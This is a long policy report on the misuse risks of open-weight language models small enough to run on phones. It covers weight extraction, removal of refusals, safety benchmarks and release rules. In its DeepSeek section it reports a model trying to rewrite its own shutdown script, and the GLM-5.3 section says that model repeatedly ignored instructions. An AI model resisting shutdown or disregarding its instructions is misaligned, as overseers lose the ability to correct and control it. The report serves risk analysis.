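A guard model is a second, usually smaller model that reads the user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and labels them safe or unsafe. The app can then block the answer or, if a message mentions self-harm, show a helpline. A guard with 1 billion parameters would take up about 0.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It would also delay the answer, because the phone would have to process each text a second time.

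Guards protect people who want protection or who don't control the phone's software. A parent who stops a child from installing other apps can make a guard quite effective, because the child can't switch to an unfiltered model. A guard could also keep a health app from showing an alarming or dangerous answer to an adult who asked an innocent question. A model on the device can also protect its user from other people. Google's *Model management in Chrome* mentions a scam detector that uses Gemini Nano, and the person at risk has no reason to turn the detector off.

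Someone who sets out to misuse an open model can run it without the guard filter. The UK AI Security Institute therefore considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as a tool for app developers, but not against determined misuse. Its ratings of different safeguards are its technical researchers' best guesses.

Even a guard that stays on will miss some harmful replies. In Kaya's study, an AI judge with 14 billion parameters, too large for a phone, labelled 21% of Qwen's replies harmful, while Kaya's own labels implied 38%. Much of the disagreement was probably about replies that the test cut off just as Qwen began to comply. A guard that reads an answer as it appears on the screen also has to judge unfinished text, though this comparison didn't test a guard directly.

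### Do closed weights on a phone stay secret?

Google keeps its control over Gemini Nano only as long as nobody copies the weights from the device.

App developers have a poor record of keeping models secret. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites a study in which researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 41% of apps with machine-learning models didn't protect them at all, and that researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did. By those percentages, about 80% of the apps exposed their models. Most of those models were probably small ones for a single task, such as recognising images, so the figures don't show how well the largest companies protect their language models.

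Encryption helps, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on phone AI, explains that the phone has to decrypt a model to run it. An attacker who controls the phone may be able to copy the model at that point. A hosted model doesn't have this problem because its weights never reach the user's device.

At least one version of Gemini Nano is already public. Google's Chrome browser stores the model on desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The Hugging Face user wave-on-discord posted a copy that other software can load, titled *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, and the page lists two models fine-tuned from it. The copy came from a desktop browser, so it doesn't show that anyone has broken the protections around Nano on Android phones.

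A copied model loses the same protections as an open one. Android's filters are part of the operating system, so they aren't copied with the model, and Google's updates no longer reach the copy. The main difference is that Google never licensed the copy for others to use, which should keep most businesses from using it but won't deter someone who already intends to break the law. A developer that puts a closed model on millions of devices should therefore plan for the chance that its weights may become public.

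## How phone-sized models can be misused, and what the phone adds

A phone-sized model with its refusals removed will attempt almost any request but do much of it badly. Whether publishing such a model makes people less safe depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools.

### Working out marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure from computer security to assess the harm from open models. The analyst first identifies who would do the harm, how, and with what resources, then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences already limit it. After that, the analyst estimates how much harm the release would add, asks how easily new defences could limit that added harm, and lists the assumptions behind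 the answer.

A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds no risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. A fraudulent email written by a model adds little risk if filters catch it as often as one written by a person. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their procedure, they found that six were incomplete. The studies of phishing and disinformation had neither examined existing defences nor shown that releasing models openly added risk, though their conclusions may still be right.

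How much a new model adds to the risk of misuse also depends on what it is compared with: a search engine, a closed chatbot (whose safeguards can also fail) or the open models already in circulation. The last comparison is the most favorable to developers, because Gemma 4 is already public and another phone model of similar ability adds almost nothing. But many such releases can together make a large difference, which only a comparison with what was available at a fixed date in the past would reveal.

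### What the phone adds

People worry that open models leave no record with a company and work without a connection, both of which are as true on a laptop as on a phone.

| | Phone | Laptop | Rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that could keep a record | None | None | The server's owner |
| Works without a connection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost to someone who owns the device | Electricity | Electricity | Rent |
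| Largest model at 4 bits | About 12 billion parameters | Tens of billions, on a well-equipped one | Hundreds of billions |
| Long jobs | Slow down as the phone heats up | Slow down less | Run at full speed |

Phones mostly increase the number of people who can run these models. About nine in ten phones in AnTuTu's sample have enough memory for Gemma 4 E2B, and many people who own a phone have no computer. A phone also holds its owner's photos, contacts and messaging apps, so someone can produce harmful material and send it from one device.

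In exchange, the user gives up ability and speed. The iPhone that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested settled at about 24 tokens a second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 150-token message takes about six seconds, and the phone could generate around 600 an hour. A server can generate far more because it reads the weights once and uses them for many conversations at the same time.

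Even when a model running on a phone leaves no record with a company, police who unlock the phone can read any conversations saved on it.

### Fraud, harassment and propaganda

Writing a convincing scam message takes little knowledge, so phone-sized models are good enough for much of this work. A fraudster might want thousands of messages, each tailored to its recipient, in a language the fraudster doesn't speak. Fraudsters can already use templates, hired writers and hosted chatbots. Email providers and banks check for suspicious links, senders and payments, regardless of how the text was written.

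Fraudsters who run an open model themselves avoid a company's monitoring. Open models also make the labelling of AI-made material less reliable, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A company that hosts a model can put a hidden statistical mark in its output or attach data about where a file came from. People who run their own copy can leave out these labels, and can usually remove a mark built into the weights by training the model further. This makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to identify machine-made propaganda. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes large open models, so the company has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

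Running a model on a phone adds little to fraud. The fraudster still has to send messages over a network, where filters can catch them, and a gang that operates at scale can rent a server. The phone's low speed matters less for harassment, because a bully may need only a few messages. But a bully can write those without a model, and the victim can block the sender either way.

Evidence of actual misuse is hard to collect because developers receive no logs from models that run locally. Investigators who find a campaign of machine-written text can also seldom tell from the text whether it came from a small local model, a large open one or a hosted chatbot. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that small models are not being misused.

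### Sexual images

The best-documented harm from local models comes from image generators, which are separate from the language models that write text. Kapoor and colleagues examined sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made such images long before these generators existed, first with Photoshop and later with face-swapping tools, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 of them. The main defence was for social media platforms to take the images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated the removal of known images across platforms.

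Open image models let people retrain a model to depict a particular person. Once somebody had shared the result, others could use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires. Closed image services could refuse such requests, but users of open models could easily get around any refusal. By early 2024 there had been several real incidents with clear victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and plausible defences hard to find.

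Casper relays a similar finding from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Offenders making these images preferred open models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where moderation and detection are unlikely. This is direct evidence that people misuse local models. It doesn't show how many of the devices were phones, although Kapoor and colleagues noted that many prominent image models could run on an iPhone.

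A phone's technical limits hinder image-based abuse less than any other harm in this section. Generating a single image doesn't require a long chain of reasoning or a large store of facts, and an offender can wait a minute for it. The phone also contains pictures of people its owner knows.

This misuse is a strong reason not to release image models carelessly, but a weak one against releasing language models such as Gemma 4, which can take in images but produces only text. Existing image models will stay in circulation whatever developers do next. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop people from getting general image models, but feasible to remove models tailored for abuse and the images. Both measures have limited effect in encrypted or anonymous groups. The researchers also warned that the volume of images of children might overwhelm the police, who have to work out which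 ones show a real child in danger.

### Malware that uses a language model

Antivirus programs can recognise ordinary malicious software by the instructions it contains. Malicious software that uses a language model to generate new instructions on each device is harder to recognise, but it needs access to a model.

If a malicious app uses a hosted model, the company running the model can cut off its access. If the app brings its own model, it has to download a gigabyte or more without anyone noticing and then run the model within Android's memory caps, while the battery drains and the phone warms up. It could instead look for a model already on the phone, but Android apps normally can't read each other's files, so it couldn't simply use another app's copy of Gemma. On phones that support Gemini Nano, it might be able to send prompts to that model, but Android would filter them.

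Two malware programs described in 2025 used open models, but neither model would fit on a phone. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, which attackers had emailed to government officials. It got its commands from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which it reached through Hugging Face's servers. In August, the security company ESET described PromptLock, a ransomware program designed to write its scripts with a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that needs about 16 GB of memory. PromptLock turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

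A phone-sized model would also be bad at controlling malware, because it often fails at tasks with many steps, and the malware's author wouldn't be there to help when a command failed on a stranger's device.

### Help with planning violence

The first results from a new counter-terrorism benchmark came out in July 2026. The testers sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. For comparison, they had software run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Almost a third of the models' answers gave meaningful help beyond what the searches found.

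The models complied 17% of the time when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. Across all requests, they fully refused 57% and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about avoiding detection and about planning or running operations with AI agents. The testers asked each question once, without follow-ups or tricks, so a persistent user would probably get more.

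The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to the largest available, and 23 of the 27 were open. The smallest would fit on a phone at 4 bits per parameter. But the headline figures pool all the models, so they don't show whether the small ones helped as much as the large ones. Smaller models weren't always more willing to help. Falcon3, an open family from Abu Dhabi whose largest version has 10 billion parameters, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's closed Claude.

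Two of the 27 were copies modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A determined user can download a copy like these, so whether an unmodified phone model would comply matters little. The quality of the answers still matters. On weapons, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave at least one that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. One such answer is a low threshold when a model answers dozens of questions, but it is still worrying for any model, open or closed, to meet it.

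The group behind the benchmark has also counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't separate hosted chatbots from models on the attacker's own device, so it doesn't show whether phone models played a part. It also doesn't show that the deaths would have been avoided without AI.

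The lack of a record matters more to a person planning violence alone than to a fraudster. A company that hosts a chatbot can notice a series of alarming conversations and alert the police, but nobody receives the conversations when the model runs on a phone. Even a model too weak to give reliable technical help may do damage by agreeing with its user over weeks of conversation, because agreeing takes no specialised knowledge. This harm is hard to measure because no single answer would look decisive.

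### Biological and chemical weapons

Making weapons that could kill very large numbers of people requires specialised knowledge, which small models mostly lack. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how this knowledge varies with model size, using five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects that someone building a weapon would need to understand. For willingness, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous requests and had an AI judge decide whether each model complied. They then multiplied the two:

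*effective dangerous capability = share of questions correct × share of dangerous requests answered*

They did this before and after removing each model's safeguards, and called the difference the safety gap.

On biology, the 1-billion-parameter Llama got about 55% of the questions right and the 405-billion-parameter one about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with requests about biological weapons from under 5%, in most of the models, to as much as 95%. If both models complied 95% of the time, multiplying accuracy by compliance would give the smallest a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. With safeguards, most models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tests only the model with safeguards learns almost nothing about the danger of a copy without them. The pattern was similar in chemistry, in computer security and among the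 Qwen models.

These figures make small models look more dangerous than they are. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% right, and with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Allowing for lucky guesses, the share of answers a model actually knew is:

*share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%*

That gives 40% for the smallest Llama and 80% for the largest. Doubling the share of known answers took about 400 times as many parameters, which fits the earlier finding that models need space to store facts.

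Even the corrected figures are weak evidence of a model's ability to help someone make weapons. Picking the right answer from four is much easier than producing a working procedure, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate dangerous ability. They also found that removing safeguards by fine-tuning lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with the greatest losses in the smaller models. A second method, which edits the weights directly, avoided these losses.

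Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and small models have since improved far more at reasoning than at storing facts. A current phone model is therefore probably better than they are at working through a problem once it has the relevant information, but not much better at supplying that information.

The importance of information to an attacker is disputed. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what a biological attack would require. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Models have improved enormously since then, and more than half of those in the July 2026 benchmark went beyond public sources at least once. But an attacker with accurate information still needs a laboratory and the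 experience to use it.

Errors also matter more in this work than in fraud. Someone who relied on a phone model for a difficult procedure would encounter mistakes like the wrong drug dose in Ren's tests and could not spot them without expertise.

The phone adds almost nothing here. Anyone who can obtain the materials and equipment for such a weapon can also get a laptop or rent a server, and would get better answers from the larger models those can run. The phone helps only someone who has no other computer or can't risk an internet connection, and few such people could do the rest of the work of building the weapon.

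### Advanced hacking and GLM-5.3

Hacking is different because a model can do much of the work itself. The most capable open model at it, as of September 2026, was GLM-5.3, which is far too large for a phone. Z.ai's own model page compares it with its predecessor and two closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in software), % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
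| ExploitBench (progress towards a working attack), % | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was clearly behind at turning them into attacks. An outside test by Irregular, a security research firm, had similar results. The model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

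In a further assessment published in September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had put the previous version level with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months before GLM-5.2. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. It also found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

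Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in how that comparison turns out. The comparison also matters less than it seems, because stronger refusals would mainly restrict people who use the model through a hosted service and can't change the weights.

The size of GLM-5.3 limits who can run it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and retrain that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But attackers without those resources could still use the model if one group with servers stripped its safeguards and sold access. Customers would need only a phone with a browser. They would have to trust the seller with their requests, but hackers already buy tools and stolen passwords from each other.

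In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the greatest effect on criminals of this kind. He argues that no single task holds them back, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change a great deal. He describes people occasionally supervising teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay hidden and spread. Anthropic has documented attacks run this way, which it discovered because the attackers used Claude and it could see the activity on its own servers. If they had used a private copy of an open model, no AI company would have seen the activity.

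For phones, the most important detail about GLM-5.3 may be that its hacking ability rose sharply without any extra parameters. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, yet the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai wrote that the ability developed faster than it expected. Dombrowski and colleagues found that danger grows with model size, but that trend rests largely on stored knowledge and may be a poorer guide to hacking, which depends more on practice and reasoning.

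A phone model could therefore become better at hacking than its size suggests, but it has a long way to go. If the rough formula for how small models catch up also holds for hacking, a model with 8 billion parameters would match GLM-5.3 after about 23 months. Even then, the phone would add little for a serious attacker, because breaking into other people's systems requires a connection and running a model for hours would heat the phone and drain its battery. The more likely user is a beginner who would never have rented a server.

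### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Models that can help attackers find software flaws can also help defenders find and fix them. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Kapoor and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage with such tools because they can see their own code and logs and can test a program before releasing it. Tse and colleagues add that an open model lets defenders work on their own computers and depend less on a few providers. Hugging Face needed an open model in July, when the safety filters of closed models blocked its investigation of a break-in.

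Critics answer that an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, but they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

The first assumption now holds only for a short time. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If defenders get the newest closed models first, they have roughly four to seven months to find and fix the vulnerabilities that an open model will later let anyone find. That is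 often enough time for a large software company, but not for a hospital that updates its systems once a year.

Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, starts from the same facts and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that people will eventually have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and argues that governments should concentrate on securing public and private systems. The two positions are closer than they look, because better defences are worth having whether or not the spread can be stopped, and delaying it helps only if defenders use the time to secure their systems.

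Phone-sized models may favour defenders more than large models do. A small model can judge whether a single message is a scam, and running on the phone lets it read private messages without passing them to a company. It usually can't complete the long series of correct steps needed to carry out an attack. Fraud is the exception, because writing a scam is about as easy as recognising one.

This argument doesn't apply to every harm. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image gains nothing from having an image generator too, and removing the picture after it has spread doesn't undo the harm. Defending against a biological weapon would take vaccines, medicines and working hospitals, which no model can supply as quickly as it can supply text.

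## Who decides on release, and under what rules

In the EU and the United States, the developer decides whether to publish a phone-sized model's weights and does not need official approval. Because nobody can recall the files afterwards, the tests the developer runs before release matter most.

Many large developers have written policies for deciding whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares a dozen of them. The companies typically name abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without new protections, and conditions under which they would halt a release. They also promise to protect the weights from theft and to limit misuse by controlling access. A company that gives its weights away can do neither, so it depends much more on judging the danger correctly before release.

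### OpenAI's worst-case test

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that refusal rates cover only the version the developer uploads, while a determined attacker would retrain it. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as possible before its release.

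They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology training covered searching the web, answering specialist questions and finding errors planted in laboratory procedures. The hacking training used 264 puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

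OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On professional-level hacking puzzles it scored 3 points below o3, and it completed none of five simulated network attacks without help.

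Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss model with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available to the public. They hadn't retrained the rival models in the same way, so the true increase was probably smaller. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High", and the company released both gpt-oss models in August.

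OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method and that OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, still had a serious complaint that OpenAI hadn't published the scores that would count as "High". OpenAI said it had set these scores in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not what score would have stopped the release.

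OpenAI's test also omitted one likely route to a more dangerous model. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the result, and a malicious user could then start from a better model than the one OpenAI tested. METR notes that this case fell outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded the question of whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured itself against a standard that rises with each release. If every new open model does 3 points better than the last on some dangerous task, and every developer considers 3 points negligible, then after ten releases the public has models that do 30 points better, although nobody decided to allow an increase that large. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise developers to consider a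 model's absolute danger too.

OpenAI's rivals are also not required to copy its test. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its release policy. The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It rates each area separately, because a model that is behind its rivals on average could still lead in one dangerous skill.

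| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A comparison with red lines, protective measures, a test without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, as well as the committee's approval |

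DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the downloadable weights separately, so it may offer a model on its website and never release the weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company tests candidates for open release without the filters it uses on its own servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that in a recent outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them.

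Testing a model without the filters shows how it behaves as downloaded. OpenAI went further and retrained its model, which shows what an attacker could turn it into. A DeepSeek model could pass a test without filters and still fail one after retraining.

The lowest tier also has the moving-target problem. As soon as another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can release a slightly weaker one under standard procedures. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also records how much a release adds to the cumulative risk. This could counteract the problem if the evaluators give it enough weight.

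Outsiders will find the policy hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and doesn't promise to publish its safety margins in full. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, although 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee can invite outside experts.

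A phone-sized model would nearly always be L1, because the strongest open models are more than a hundred times larger. Manipulation is the most likely exception, since persuasive writing requires little stored knowledge.

### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, the developer widens access over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages over about two weeks. The developer can stop the release if early users find a serious problem, and defenders get time to prepare. But a staged release normally ends with the weights published, so it delays the risk without removing it.

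In a tiered release, the conditions depend on how dangerous the model is, and developers may never publish the most dangerous models. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach. They suggest that, with careful design, developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. One leak would defeat this restriction. Meta gave the original LLaMA only to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.

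The two approaches work together, and DeepSeek considers a staged release for models in its middle tier. Staging the release of a phone-sized model puts little burden on the developer, but it's useful only if somebody tests the model during the delay.

Özcan and colleagues' *Beyond the Binary* (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

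### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Reports followed that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

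The signatories argue that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI cheaply, strengthen competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they consider closed models risky too, since a few companies become single points of failure and outsiders can't examine what goes wrong.

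Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all models above a certain level of capability, open or closed.

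Both sides therefore oppose a ban. They part over two claims in the letter.

One argument for openness is that it helps people build safeguards. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where many programmers can find and fix faults. Amodei doubts that open models necessarily bring the same benefit. The comparison works well for research, since outsiders used open models for much of the work on data filtering and resistance to tampering. It is much weaker for protection after release, because someone who misuses a model can keep the faulty version, whereas the owner of a web server wants a repair and installs it.

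The signatories also argue that broad access helps defenders, who need models as capable as attackers' models to detect and rehearse attacks. Amodei replies that the opposite is at least as likely, citing biology, where vaccines take years to produce and distribute. The letter's argument is fairly strong for hacking, where a company can distribute a fix in days, but weak for biology.

Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how many attackers and defenders will use it or how fast hospitals will install updates. He also doesn't say which models are "sufficiently capable", and the effect of his proposal depends almost entirely on that. If the threshold were high, today's phone models would be exempt and the two sides would hardly disagree about them.

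Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

### What the law asks of small open models

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they release the model under a free and open-source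 licence. The developer of a model like Gemma 4 E2B therefore has fairly few duties under the Act.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and that it emphasises safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

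California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release one and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law prohibits publishing weights.

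The White House has a voluntary review for advanced models. In August it planned to exempt open ones, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. In October the administration still hadn't published the rules. It was also unclear which models they covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Congress has advanced a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

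### Counting operations

The EU, California and New York all use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which rules apply. A standard estimate is:

*training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Take an assumed phone model with 4 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

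*6 × 4 billion × 10 trillion = 2.4 × 10²³ operations*

| Rule | Threshold, operations | The phone model, compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 2.4 times as much |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.4% |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 0.24% |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 0.24% |

The first figure comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, and the others are in the laws themselves. The model would have to meet only the EU's basic duties. Its developer would have to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the next EU threshold.

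Regulators can use training compute as a measure before a model exists, because the developer knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI took the risks of gpt-oss-120b seriously enough to run its worst-case test on the model, which was trained for 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to its model card. If each chip averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That is under a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 3% of the American thresholds.

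The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

OpenAI wants rules based on what a model can do. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked for independent assessments and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. Such rules could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a computing threshold would miss. They are harder to apply because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it, and careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe. A sensible compromise is to use computing to decide which models need the most thorough tests and to screen the rest with a short, cheap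 test.

### When someone else shrinks the model

When Alibaba published the model that PrismML compressed into Bonsai 27B, it also settled what an iPhone could run a few months later.

The size-based rules probably didn't require anyone to test either version for dangers. Alibaba said it had trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for the 27-billion-parameter model behind Bonsai, training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

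PrismML would be unlikely to take on the developer's duties under EU rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Compression normally takes far less. Adapting Ternix's three-valued model, for example, took 650 million tokens, while developers train the originals on trillions.

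Models can only be compressed so far, which limits the size of model that fits on a phone. At the one-bit Bonsai's 1.125 bits per weight, 6 GB holds about 43 billion parameters, with no room left for the conversation. A developer who publishes a model of up to about 40 billion parameters should expect somebody to try it on a phone. At the same compression, gpt-oss-20b would take about 3 GB and could fit, but gpt-oss-120b would be too large at more than 16 GB. The limit will rise if compression improves, and developers can't withdraw weights they have already released.

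Defenders of the present rules can argue that testing the large model also covers the compressed one, and for ability this is mostly right. Compression made Bonsai worse at everything PrismML measured, so a model too weak at full size to help someone make a weapon is unlikely to become more useful on a phone. Compression can make a model refuse more or less often, but a developer of open weights has to assume that users can remove refusals anyway.

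Because compression can make a mid-sized model run on a phone, a developer who publishes one should ask whether it would be acceptable in the hands of anyone with a good phone, rather than just anyone with a powerful computer. The answer will usually be the same for both groups when the risk is weapons or serious hacking, but it may differ for harassment or for someone planning violence alone.

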